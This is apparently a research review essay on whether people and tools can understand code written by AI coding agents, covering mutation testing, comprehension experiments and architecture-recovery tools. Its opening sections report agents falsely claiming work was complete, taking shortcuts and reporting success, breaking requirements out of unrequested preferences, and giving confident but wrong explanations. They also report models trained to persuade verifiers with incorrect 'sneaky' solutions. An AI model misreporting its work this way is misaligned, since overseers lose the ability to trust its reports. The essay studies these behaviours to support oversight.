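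Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. Outright deception may be uncommon. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups small repositories, each containing a tempting shortcut. Two set-ups took the shortcut and reported the job as done in two of their 12 runs, but most never did this.

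Models also make errors when they summarize existing code. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), a model read two codebases and listed requirements as fulfilled by the code. Human checkers found that the code did not fulfill 7 of the 114. Six of the errors were among 58 requirements from student code, and one was among 56 from Mattermost, an established messaging program. Mattermost's clearer code may have helped the model, but the checkers may also have missed errors because the code is complex.

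### Whether agents give their real reasons

Finished code doesn't show an agent's real reasons for its choices, so researchers test the stated reasons indirectly. An explanation that names the true cause of a choice should help a reader predict what the agent would do in different circumstances.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied this test to models' explanations of their own behaviour. A second model read a transcript, with or without the explanation, and predicted how the first model would respond to altered inputs. The explanations from two standard models did not help any of the five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

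These tests were not about software design, and an earlier study of different tasks had a more positive result. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that a model can make its predictions without using the explanation, so the predictor may be part of the reason when an explanation doesn't improve predictions. The evidence justifies treating a coding agent's stated reason as a hypothesis, but we can't use it to estimate how often such reasons are false.

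*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case that is closer to a design decision. An agent was required to apply new data only to fields that had failed, and it first considered a design that did this. It then decided that it wanted to keep a certain error, although the task didn't call for this, and chose a design that broke the requirement. A summary based on the finished code could describe that design correctly without revealing the preference behind it.

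A team can sometimes do without the agent's real reason. Naur required that someone be able to justify each part of a program, and a good justification found afterwards may work just as well. The real reason matters when it depends on an assumption that could be false or stop being true, because the team then needs to know what to recheck.

One remedy is to decide the reasons for code before writing it. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), the agent asks the programmer to make design decisions, records them in an editable list and links them to the code, so a person has considered each recorded reason. Murphy et al. (2026), in *Abductive Vibe Coding*, instead turn an agent's argument for its program into a checklist of claims. For the shop's longer wait, the list might include "the bank is slow at the end of the month" and "no other time limit depends on this one". The shop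 could check the first claim in its logs. Checking the second would have revealed the conflict with the queue, but only if that claim was on the list.

### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

Unlike a comment, a test fails when the code disagrees with it. But its author still has to know the right answer. Suppose the shop charges £5 for delivery and nothing on orders of £50 or more, with express delivery always £8 extra. An agent misreads "£50 or more" as "more than £50" and writes this function, which takes totals in whole pounds:

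```python
def delivery_charge(total, express):
    """Return the delivery charge in pounds."""
    if total < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative total")
    charge = 5
    if total > 50:
        charge = 0
    if express:
        charge = charge + 8
    return charge
```

The same agent then writes a test for an order of exactly £50 and expects a charge of £5. The test passes, and the customer pays for delivery that should have been free.

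The mistake can enter the test if the agent misreads the task again or takes the expected answer from the code it has just written. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how seeing the code affects the tests a model writes. They had five models write solutions to short Python tasks and kept faulty ones that passed most of the existing tests. The models then wrote tests either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a fresh one with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

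Tests that models wrote after seeing the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected about 25%. The difference appeared in all five models, and neither the number of tests nor the share of lines they ran explained it. When a model had the code, adding the task description helped by only about two percentage points, which suggests that the model took its expected answers mainly from the code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found a similar effect. When models saw buggy code, only about 3% of their tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one.

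It therefore helps to have tests written in a fresh session, before the code or without access to it. The tests can still reflect a misreading of the task, and even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults. The tasks were small and the faults deliberately difficult, so the detection rates may not apply to ordinary projects. A reviewer should still check the expected results against the task, especially at boundaries such as £50.

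### Mutation testing

A team can measure how closely its tests constrain the code by introducing small deliberate faults, called mutations, one at a time and checking whether the tests catch them. A test catches a mutation if it passes on the original code and fails on the altered version. Researchers also use mutations to test human readers.

The agent has written four tests for the delivery function. They check that delivery costs £5 for a £20 order, £5 for a £50 order, nothing for a £60 order, and £13 for a £20 express order. The table shows which of eight mutations the tests catch.

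| Original | Mutation | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| `total < 0` | `total <= 0` | No |
| `charge = 5` | `charge = 6` | Yes, by the £20 order |
| `total > 50` | `total >= 50` | Yes, by the £50 order |
| `total > 50` | `total > 51` | No |
| `charge = 0` | `charge = 1` | Yes, by the £60 order |
| `if express` | `if not express` | Yes, by the £20 order |
| `charge + 8` | `charge - 8` | Yes, by the express order |
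| `return charge` | `return 0` | Yes, by the £20 order |

The mutation score is the number of mutations caught divided by the number that change the program's behaviour. Here it is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Replacing `total > 50` with `total >= 51` would not count, because the two conditions always give the same result for whole pounds.

The two surviving mutations show which tests are missing. An order of £0 would expose the first, and an order of £51 would expose the second. If the agent adds both tests, using its code's current output as the expected results, the score rises to 100%.

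The function is still wrong. One of the "faults" in the table, `total >= 50`, is the correct code, and the agent's test rejects it. A high mutation score shows that the tests would detect changes to the present behaviour, which may not be the behaviour the shop wanted. The score also depends on which mutations are used. Adding one that deletes the check for negative totals would lower the score to 8 out of 9, because all six tests would still pass. Mutations cannot represent every missing feature, since a tool can alter only code that exists.

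Agents' tests often compare well with people's on this measure. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports average mutation scores of 75% for Claude, 65% for Cursor, 55% for Codex and 57% for human-written tests. Writing tests from a specification seems harder. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), letting agents also run a correct program barely raised the score from about 38%, and their tests often left out edge cases and combinations of inputs.

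A mutation score predicts the detection of real faults only if tests that catch small, simple faults also tend to catch complicated ones. The evidence for this is mixed. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) cites earlier research in which the link between mutation scores and real faults was much weaker after controlling for the number of tests. In the invented shop, the key generator's tests could get a perfect mutation score without exposing the double charge.

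### Training models to write checkable answers

Another approach is to train models to write answers that others can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. They first trained a model only to give correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became so odd that human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, judged them more slowly and less accurately.

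They instead trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was then rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The next round's verifier trained partly on these solutions, which made it harder to fool.

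Over several rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct more often, but they were correct less often than those of the model trained for accuracy alone. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 60% accuracy instead of 80%.

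In a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws, contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions as the model's training went on. The researchers could reward honest solutions because they knew the right answer to every problem. A software team usually doesn't have the right answers, and training that rewards an explanation only for convincing a reader could produce persuasive errors.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learns to solve the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a checkable form with the same final answer. In their experiments with smaller models, the solver reached 57.0% accuracy and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The rewriting model only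 has to preserve the solver's final answer, so its argument may differ from the solver's.

Later work has measured legibility without training for it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether parts of 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 models helped weaker models, and leading open models did relatively poorly. Prover-verifier training is part of scalable oversight, which aims to supervise models that may outperform their supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. The results so far concern self-contained problems, and a codebase is much harder.

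### Predicting the behaviour, then running the code

A team can check an explanation today without special training or access to the model's reasoning:

1. One person reads the task, chooses inputs that include its boundaries, and writes down the required results.
2. Someone who has not seen the code reads the explanation and predicts the result for each input.
3. The team runs the code and compares all three sets of results.

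The table does this for two possible explanations of the delivery function.

| Order | Task requires | Prediction from "free at £50 or more" | Prediction from "free above £50" | Code returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20, standard | £5 | £5 | £5 | £5 |
| £50, standard | £0 | £0 | £5 | £5 |
| £50, express | £8 | £8 | £13 | £13 |
| £60, express | £8 | £8 | £8 | £8 |

The explanation "free at £50 or more" repeats the task but is false of the code, so its prediction for exactly £50 fails. The explanation "free above £50" is true of the code, and all its predictions succeed. In that case, only a comparison with the task shows that the code is wrong, so someone must write down the required results before seeing the explanation or the code.

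Correct predictions do not show that an explanation was useful if the predictor could have guessed the results without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) deals with this by asking for predictions before and after the predictor receives the explanation. A team can do the same and use the improvement to measure how much the explanation contributed.

The inputs should include problems outside the component, such as a slow bank for the payment handler. Even then, correctly predicting what the handler, the queue and the key generator each do on their own would not reveal the double charge. Someone would have to predict what the three do together.

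## Whether people understand the agent-written code they accept

A person can be given a correct explanation of the code they accepted and still be unable to work with it. Several research groups have therefore tested people's understanding directly. Participants produced code with and without AI help, then did tasks that depended on understanding it. With AI, they usually completed more of the work or finished it sooner, but their understanding did not improve to match. In several experiments, they understood their code less well than people who had written more of it themselves.

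### Four measures of understanding

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they infer it from how well people do certain tasks. The table shows four kinds of task, using the invented shop's delivery function as the code someone has just accepted.

| Measure | Example | How someone could succeed without understanding much |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Pick your function out of two that do the same thing | Remember what the code looked like |
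| Fault finding | Find the line where someone has changed `charge + 8` to `charge - 8` | Remember the original line |
| Explanation | Say what the function is for, or what would happen without the express check | Guess from the names in the code |
| Extension | Make express delivery free for orders above £100 | Try changes until the tests pass |

People can also fail these tasks despite understanding the code. An engineer may know why a function exists and forget its name by the next day, so recall is probably the weakest measure of the four. Extending the code is closest to the work a team needs done, and to Naur's test of whether a programmer can respond to a demand for change. But success also depends on general programming skill and on how good the original code was.

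### Faults in written, generated and unseen code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* measured understanding through fault finding. Its 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers, and each received three short Java tasks: removing the final line break from a text, converting percentages to grades, and calculating an invoice. They did one task by hand and one with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They did not tell participants that they would test understanding, because that might have made participants study the code unusually closely.

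The participants' programs had to pass a set of tests. The researchers then put four mutations into each program, such as an off-by-one number or a reversed condition, and asked the participants to find them. In the third task, participants searched for five mutations in a program they had never seen.

| | Written by hand | Produced with the model | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
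| Seconds per mutation found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Marked lines that were not mutations | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between tasks and participants. Participants were slower with generated code than with their own, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.043). The gap between generated and unseen code was much larger. Prompting a model and fitting its answer into a program therefore seems to give people a good part of the understanding they would get from writing the code themselves.

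For these tasks, using the model also seems worthwhile. It cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, while the later search for mutations took only half a minute longer. But participants checked generated code less accurately, missing an average of 0.8 of the four mutations, compared with 0.5 in their own code.

Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the mutations they found in their own programs, but for only 34% of the mutations they found in generated programs. The researchers acknowledge that they may have measured recall as well as comprehension. They tested people in the same session, and memory of particular lines fades, so the advantage of writing code by hand could be smaller a month later.

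Each task required only one method, a named block of code within a program. Participants used a chat window instead of an agent, and the model was a compressed Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off. In ten trials before the experiment, this model never solved the grading task on the first attempt from the description alone. People who used it often had to find out what was wrong, which may have taught them something about the code. They would have less reason to examine the code if a current agent got the task right immediately. But the researchers also mention that a better model might write code closer to what developers expect, making it easier to follow.

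### Building a website with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested people who had used an agent. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to program a variant of noughts and crosses, played on a five-by-five board with two symbols per turn. Half the students used an agent that edited their files, summarised its changes and let them accept or reject each edit. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short examples of syntax, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

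The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 model-written questions about their own code, and could see only the parts of it quoted in the questions.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
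| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Overall, the agent users scored much lower, by more than 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d). When asked to recognise their own code, they scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. They were also much worse at saying what a piece of code was for, which is the first thing Naur expected of someone who has a program's theory.

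The two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code. The questions do seem answerable from general knowledge. In one, the students saw an HTML element and the script that updated it, and had to say what would happen if someone renamed the element but not the reference to it. A student who knows JavaScript can work out from those lines alone that the element would stop updating. The result is mildly reassuring about local changes, but it provides little evidence about changes whose effects appear in code the person cannot see.

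Finally, the students all used the syntax chatbot to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button in 20 minutes. The two groups did about equally well, possibly because two effects offset each other. In the researchers' statistical model, starting with more complete programs raised agent users' scores on this task by about 18 percentage points, while their poorer comprehension lowered them by about 20. These estimates are less secure than the comparisons between groups, because the experiment assigned the tools at random but not the students' comprehension.

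Among students who used a chatbot, those who knew more about web programming wrote better programs, while students who used the agent produced good programs regardless of how much they knew. In both groups, the more knowledgeable students understood their code better. The quality of an agent user's finished website therefore did not indicate whether that student could explain the code.

The experiment compared an agent with a deliberately limited chatbot. A comparison with no AI might have given a different result. All the participants were students, and the model is now old.

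### Work on code that someone else wrote

Professional programmers mostly change existing programs. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add two features of similar difficulty to a sports website of 3,818 lines, the first without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the second with it. The researchers varied which feature came first. The students' code passed an average of 4.2 of the 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. On questions about the codebase, they scored 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

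With only 15 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. All of them used Copilot second, when they already knew the website. That familiarity should have raised their scores in the Copilot condition, so it may have hidden some harm caused by the tool.

Passing the tests did not reliably show that students understood the code. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension, and described the work as "copying and pasting the first solution it gave, which was the correct one". Another passed nine tests but scored zero when asked to predict what removing a piece of existing code would do.

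Other experiments also found that AI improved performance without improving comprehension. The Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* describes a study of 275 students who used either ChatGPT, an AI tutor that gave hints without full solutions, or ordinary web resources. Both AI groups did better on the exercises, but neither gained in code comprehension. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* summarises a study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues (2026), which found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. However, the participants who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it.

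Shen and Tamkin (2026) did find a loss. The same summary reports that 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, and that those with AI help scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had let the AI write the code. According to Qiao and colleagues, the gap was largest on questions about debugging. The quiz tested knowledge of the library, which is related to understanding one's own program but not the same.

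RDEL's newsletter article *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* reports an experiment in which participants, ranging from bachelor's students to professionals, struggled to explain AI-assisted code they had written twenty minutes earlier. They struggled most where the tool had done most of the work. They finished in a median of 43 minutes with AI and 63 without, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for practice between the two tasks. The newsletter's summary doesn't show how much worse the explanations were with AI.

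Comprehension may have fallen in one study and merely failed to rise in the other because the researchers asked about different kinds of code. Balepur and colleagues asked about code that one group had written and the other had mostly received from an agent. Qiao and colleagues asked largely about existing code that nobody in the study had written. If people learn a program mainly by writing it, an AI tool would reduce understanding more in the first study than in the second.

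### Habits of the people who understood more

People who used the same tool differed widely in how well they understood the resulting code. Balepur and colleagues compared comprehension scores among agent users who reviewed the agent's edits in different ways. A student who used several of these ways can appear in more than one row.

| What the student did with the agent's edits | Students | Average score |
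|---|---|---|
| Sent the next prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 62% |
| Rejected edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 66% |
| Accepted all the edits at once | 20 | 66% |
| Accepted the edits file by file | 7 | 78% |

Even the students who went file by file scored below the average for chatbot users, which was about 84% across the four types of question. These students already knew more about web programming than those who accepted edits automatically. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for this prior knowledge, but they describe the analysis as exploratory, and seven students are too few for a firm conclusion.

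Scores followed a similar pattern when students were grouped by how they prompted the agent. Students who pasted in the task's requirements averaged 65%, and those who translated the requirements into technical terms averaged 74%. The six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%. They may have asked because they were already lost, but their scores don't support the idea that asking for explanations makes up for not writing the code.

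Comments did not clearly help either. Agent users understood their programs better when their JavaScript file was shorter and had a smaller share of comment lines. This result is also exploratory, based on 27 people, and doesn't show that comments do harm. A longer program contains more to understand, regardless of its comments. One student said that comments made it easy to see where to add features, but that not having fully reviewed the code made it much harder to understand everything.

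In the study by Qiao and colleagues, the eight students who scored highest with Copilot switched from writing or inserting code back to looking at it about 11 times on average, while the other seven did so about twice. The higher-scoring students spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, and the lower-scoring students spent 24%. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* similarly found that participants were slower to find mutations if they had kept more of the model's lines and copied more of the task description into their prompts.

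All these results could arise because better programmers both check more and understand more. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) describes how checking and understanding can reinforce each other. It analyses 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden, who built apps in teams over eight weeks. Students needed to know a subject to notice the AI's mistakes, but often used the AI because they lacked that knowledge. Relying on the AI then gave them fewer chances to learn the subject, so telling such students to check the output is not enough. Some broke this cycle by having the AI explain things they did not understand, or by rewriting its code. One wrote, "I rewrote it and made sure I understood it before I used it".

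Researchers would have to assign such habits at random to find out whether they cause understanding. The experiment by Balepur and colleagues comes close, because it randomly assigned half the students to write their own code, and those students understood it much better. In the Munich study, however, a tutor that withheld full solutions did not improve comprehension. For critical code, rewriting a small part or reviewing it file by file takes little effort and may well help, but no experiment has yet shown how much.

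### Awareness of the gap

People seem to have some idea of how well they understand AI-written code. Students in the website experiment who said they understood their program tended to score higher on questions about it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, participants who rated their understanding higher also found mutations faster. But although the group as a whole did worse with generated code, 18 of the 33 participants who compared their two programs rated their understanding of both the same. Another 12 gave their own program the higher rating, and 3 gave it to the generated one.

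Knowing that they understand less of the code doesn't necessarily change what people do. Agent users in the website experiment recognised that they understood less and still preferred the agent. Ten participants in the mutation experiment admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One of them said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

Professionals describe the same choice. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents, most of them at large technology companies, and surveyed 80 more. Some interviewees said they knowingly accepted code they did not understand, because it worked and they had deadlines to meet. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one said, adding that he had no choice but to carry on. The interviewees use agents heavily and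 help to build them, so they are probably not typical of the profession.

### Whether other developers can change the code later

The loss of understanding might matter little if other people could still easily understand and work on the code. Borg and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment in which developers changed code that others had written with or without AI help. They did not find the AI-assisted code harder to maintain.

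This counts against the view that AI-assisted code is inherently harder to work with. It is compatible with the other experiments because they compared people's knowledge of code they had just produced. Borg and colleagues studied newcomers, who knew neither kind of code at the start. One participant's remark in the mutation experiment suggests that familiarity and expectation can matter more than who wrote the code. He said human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unseen program as an example, but a model had written that program too.

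Some people interviewed by Lyu and colleagues disagree about the code itself. They complained that agents add new conditions to already long functions instead of reorganising them, and leave old versions in place. One reported finding the same thousand lines in two places, and an unused function. Such problems may build up over many changes, which would make them hard to detect in an experiment with a single round of maintenance.

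Newcomers in a real team can also ask the author. In Naur's compiler example, group B had the documentation but still needed group A's advice. If the author accepted agent-written code without understanding it, the code may be no harder to read, but a newcomer has nobody to ask why it is written that way.

### From one programmer to a whole system

People may not need to understand a change until long after they accept it, but most of the experiments lasted only an hour or two. The students in Ahmad's study had eight weeks, long enough for some to need code they had accepted earlier. One who wanted to change such code found even the simplest syntax of the language hard to follow. Others submitted fragments of their program to a chatbot that had no access to the rest, and got back code that did not fit their database or requirements. The diaries show how such problems arise, but Ahmad did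 not count how often they occurred or test what the students understood.

At work, the volume of code makes the problem worse. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and said, "There is really no way to read it. People have started to give up." Some teams responded by handing faults back to an agent and running the tests on its repair. In the survey, 54% of respondents called this practice effective, the lowest rating of the 12 practices.

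Hardly any studies have tested what a team knows about a large system. Vibe-GUIDE, a display that shows how the components of an agent-built program are connected, comes closer, but its experiment had only 16 participants. The comprehension experiments tested individuals, mostly students, and the largest codebase among those described here had 3,818 lines. The company that He and colleagues studied had 6.5 million lines of code.

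A larger system would also need different questions. The invented shop's engineers could each score 100% on all four measures for their own component without any of them knowing that the two time limits conflict.

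## Producing a description of the whole system

When each member of a team knows only one component, the team still needs an account of how the components work together. If nobody has written one, someone can try to reconstruct it from the code, which researchers call software architecture recovery. Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) report in *The Code of Theseus* that most automatic recovery tools group files, classes or functions that depend on one another. Language models can now also name the groups, explain them and draw diagrams. De Luca, Santilli and colleagues (2026) report in *CIAO* that their tool writes a complete architecture document for a repository in a few minutes and at little cost. The model guesses some of what is in such a document and leaves out most of what is in the code, even though the document reads like an account of the whole system.

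### From source files to an overview

Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues (2025), in *CodeWiki*, describe an open-source tool that works in five steps:

1. **Parse the files.** A parser turns each file into a tree that shows which functions and classes it contains.
2. **Extract the dependencies.** The tool finds function calls, imports and other ways in which one component uses another. It records them all as the same kind of link, "A depends on B", and joins the links into a graph.
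3. **Group the components.** The tool looks for components that nothing else depends on, since these are often where users enter the program. It then divides the code into modules and smaller modules, based on dependencies and on which components seem to belong together.
4. **Describe each of the smallest modules.** An agent reads the module's code, follows its dependencies and writes a page about it. If the module is too complex, the agent hands parts of it to other agents.
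5. **Summarise the summaries.** A model writes the page for each larger module from the pages of the modules inside it, and continues upwards until it has an overview of the repository.

The first two steps are mostly calculation. The same parser gives the same links every time, and a programmer can check any link by opening the file. Later steps depend on a model's judgement, and the finished page usually doesn't show which step produced each statement. The table sorts four statements that an overview of the invented shop might contain.

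| Statement | Source | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Nine components depend on the price library | Computed | Count the links |
| The handler, the queue and the key generator form a payments module | Inferred | Ask whether people who change one usually need the others |
| The queue resends orders so that none is lost | Inferred | Ask whoever made the decision, or find a record of it |
| The key generator prevents duplicate charges | Inferred, and false | Test the three components together |

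Computed links can also be incomplete. A parser may miss a dependency that doesn't appear as a call or import, such as when one component stores a message that another later reads. Parsers also fail outright on some code. The analysis tool that Sas and colleagues used finished on only 12,664 of 14,525 repositories.

Tools differ in how much of the code they show the model. Sas and colleagues gave it only the dependency graph and project files such as installation guides and configuration, with no program code. For one large Java project, this input came to 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 653,000 for the code. De Luca and colleagues instead gave the model nearly all the source code as one long text. *AI-Guided Exploration of Large-Scale Codebases* (Alebachew, 2025) describes a prototype that computes its diagrams from the code and uses a model only to suggest what to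 look at and to summarise it. This keeps the model's guesses out of the diagrams, but Alebachew had not yet tested the prototype with users.

A team can check some inferred statements automatically. When Sas and colleagues had three models draw architecture diagrams, 3,666 of the diagrams failed to display. In 83% of these, the model had drawn an arrow to an undeclared element. A simple program can catch that mistake. It can also compare each remaining arrow with the computed links and mark any that match none. Those arrows may be invented, or they may be real dependencies that the parser missed.

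### How details disappear between levels

Each round of summarising leaves something out. Suppose that a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, and that there are four rounds between the code and the overview. Its chance of reaching the top is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

When two details matter only in combination, both must reach the overview. If the summaries lose them independently, the chance of that is 0.66 × 0.66, or about 0.43. In the invented shop, a reader needs both the handler's 36 seconds and the queue's 30 seconds to see the conflict, but the overview would include both less than half the time. For both to reach the overview nine times in ten, each round of summarizing would have to keep each detail with a probability of about 98.7%.

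The 90% is assumed rather than measured, and the losses may not be independent. If the summaries always kept or dropped both details together, the chance of keeping both would be 0.66. If keeping one made the summaries more likely to drop the other, it could be as low as 0.31. A team can influence this by telling the model to keep certain kinds of fact at every level, such as time limits, retries and data that several components share, but that only helps with the kinds of detail someone thought to list.

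Models keep the details that seem important when they summarize, so they may drop one whose importance is visible only from another module. For example, a 30-second limit looks minor on a page about the queue, so a model might reasonably leave it out. The model that writes the next level may then never see it.

In practice, overviews are very selective. In a sample of 1,000 repositories, the typical architecture document in Sas and colleagues' study was between about 800 and 1,900 words long, depending on the model. Together with a separate list of requirements, it named between 13% and 31% of the repository's code units (modules, files or types). The documents may have covered more, because they can describe a unit without naming it. A reader can always go down a level to find what the overview omits, but the overview may not show that two particular pages need to be read together.

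### What the quality scores compare

Scoring a description of a whole system requires something to compare it with, but there is no single correct description. Hoang and colleagues used the official documentation of seven open-source projects. Models turned each project's documentation into a hierarchy of requirements, such as covering a particular feature. Three models, one of which had helped to write the requirements, then judged whether the generated documentation met each of the most specific ones. The researchers averaged the three verdicts on each requirement and combined the averages up the hierarchy, giving more important requirements more weight.

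CodeWiki scored 68.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for DeepWiki, a commercial tool. It led by 18.5 points on one project, which accounts for more than half of the overall lead, and by an average of 2.4 points on the other six. It did worse than DeepWiki on the two projects written in C and C++. Nobody systematically checked the requirements by hand. In a small trial, three people preferred CodeWiki in seven of nine comparisons.

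A score of 69% means that the documentation covered about that share of the weighted topics. The judges compared it with requirements taken from official documentation, so they could miss a false statement about the code. Official documentation also covers only what a project's maintainers chose to explain, so a description gets no credit for an important interaction they left out.

Other evaluations use different references. *Remember Your Trace* (2026) splits documentation into single claims and has a model compare each with the source code, which is a better test of whether the documentation is true. *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* (2026) takes its criteria from an international documentation standard and GitHub's style guide. Several of these criteria, such as conciseness and legibility, concern how a text reads, so a wrong description can meet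 them.

That difference matters because generated descriptions are better written than they are accurate. Sas and colleagues had a model rate documents from 1 to 5. The best of their three generators averaged 4.1 for clarity and 4.3 for internal consistency, but 3.0 for correctness. The generator that wrote the least scored highest on everything except completeness, where the other two scored slightly higher.

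A model's general impression of a document also may not reflect how useful the document is. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, give an example in which a model rated two documents 5 out of 5. Another model could correctly fill in all four missing details in a feature description when using one of the documents, but none when using the other.

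Wang and colleagues therefore score documentation by what a model can do with it. They took features from 4,170 past pull requests and asked a model whether the repository already had each feature, which files implemented it, and which words were missing from a description of it. Their experiments used 480 of these cases. Documentation from the tool in *RepoAgent* (2024), which describes every function and class separately, gave the best results of the six kinds tested. DeepWiki, which summarises whole modules, gave the worst. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 when given the most documentation.

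| Documentation | Finding the right files (score out of 100) | Missing details filled in exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 17% |
| DeepWiki | 44 | 23% |
| RepoAgent | 70 | 27% |

This fits the idea that summaries lose details, although the comparison isn't entirely fair. DeepWiki could not run on the same model as the other tools, and questions about files and missing words favour detailed pages. An engineer who wants to know how a system is organised might still prefer the module summaries. The average feature also involved only two files, so the right files were often in one place and the benchmark provides little evidence about interactions across a system.

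Better documentation also seemed to help an agent fix reported problems. The agent fixed 25 of 57 without generated documentation, 27 with DeepWiki's and 30 with RepoAgent's, though with so few problems these differences could be due to chance.

### Rebuilding a program from its description

If a description captures a system's design, someone should be able to rebuild the system from it. Sas and colleagues tested this on 29 modest-sized Python libraries. An agent had to write each library from scratch, given a statement of the library's purpose, a list of the names that the tests used, and 30% of the tests. In half the conditions, it also received requirements and an architecture document that a model had recovered from the original code.

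The extra documents made little difference to how well the new library worked. It passed 33.7% of the hidden tests without them and 35.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But the documents brought the library's structure closer to the original. The match between the new and original modules, excluding modules already revealed by the list of names, rose from 0.54 to 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. The score rose mainly because the agent recreated more of the original modules.

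The documents therefore conveyed which parts the system had, but there is no clear evidence that they conveyed how it behaved. About 69% of the attempts used all their allotted steps, so a stronger agent or more steps might have made better use of the documents. Matching the original structure also doesn't make a design good, because the original may have been badly organised. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat an accurate list of modules as proof that a description explains how the system works.

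The 22 developers in De Luca and colleagues' study were more favourable. Each reviewed a generated document for a repository they had contributed to, and they generally found the documents valuable, easy to understand and broadly accurate. They saw weaknesses in the diagrams, the descriptions of deployment and the high-level account of the system's surroundings. Sas and colleagues note that the repositories were small and that most of the reviewers were researchers. The reviewers already knew the code, so they could notice errors that a newcomer would accept.

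### What agents miss when they compare code

An agent can write a good account of a system only if it understands code spread over many places. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, tested this understanding at Microsoft Research with CABRA, a program that generates coding tasks and makes them larger in one respect at a time. They gave models 6,840 tasks based on artificial programs. The tasks included deleting every unused function and passing a new value down a chain of function calls. The largest involved 200 functions that the model had to change, or 200 that it had to leave alone.

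Models without tools did worse as the tasks grew. Agents with tools stayed nearly perfect on most tasks, because they could search the text for a name or write a short script to trace the calls. The main exception was a set of tasks with up to 200 separate instructions, where most agents eventually did worse.

The researchers then designed a task that was harder to solve by searching. They gave agents two classes, which are units of code that group related functions and data, and asked them to move everything the classes had in common into a shared third class. The generator disguised the common code by renaming variables, reordering lines or splitting one calculation into several. The agents' accuracy fell sharply as the classes grew from 5 lines to 200.

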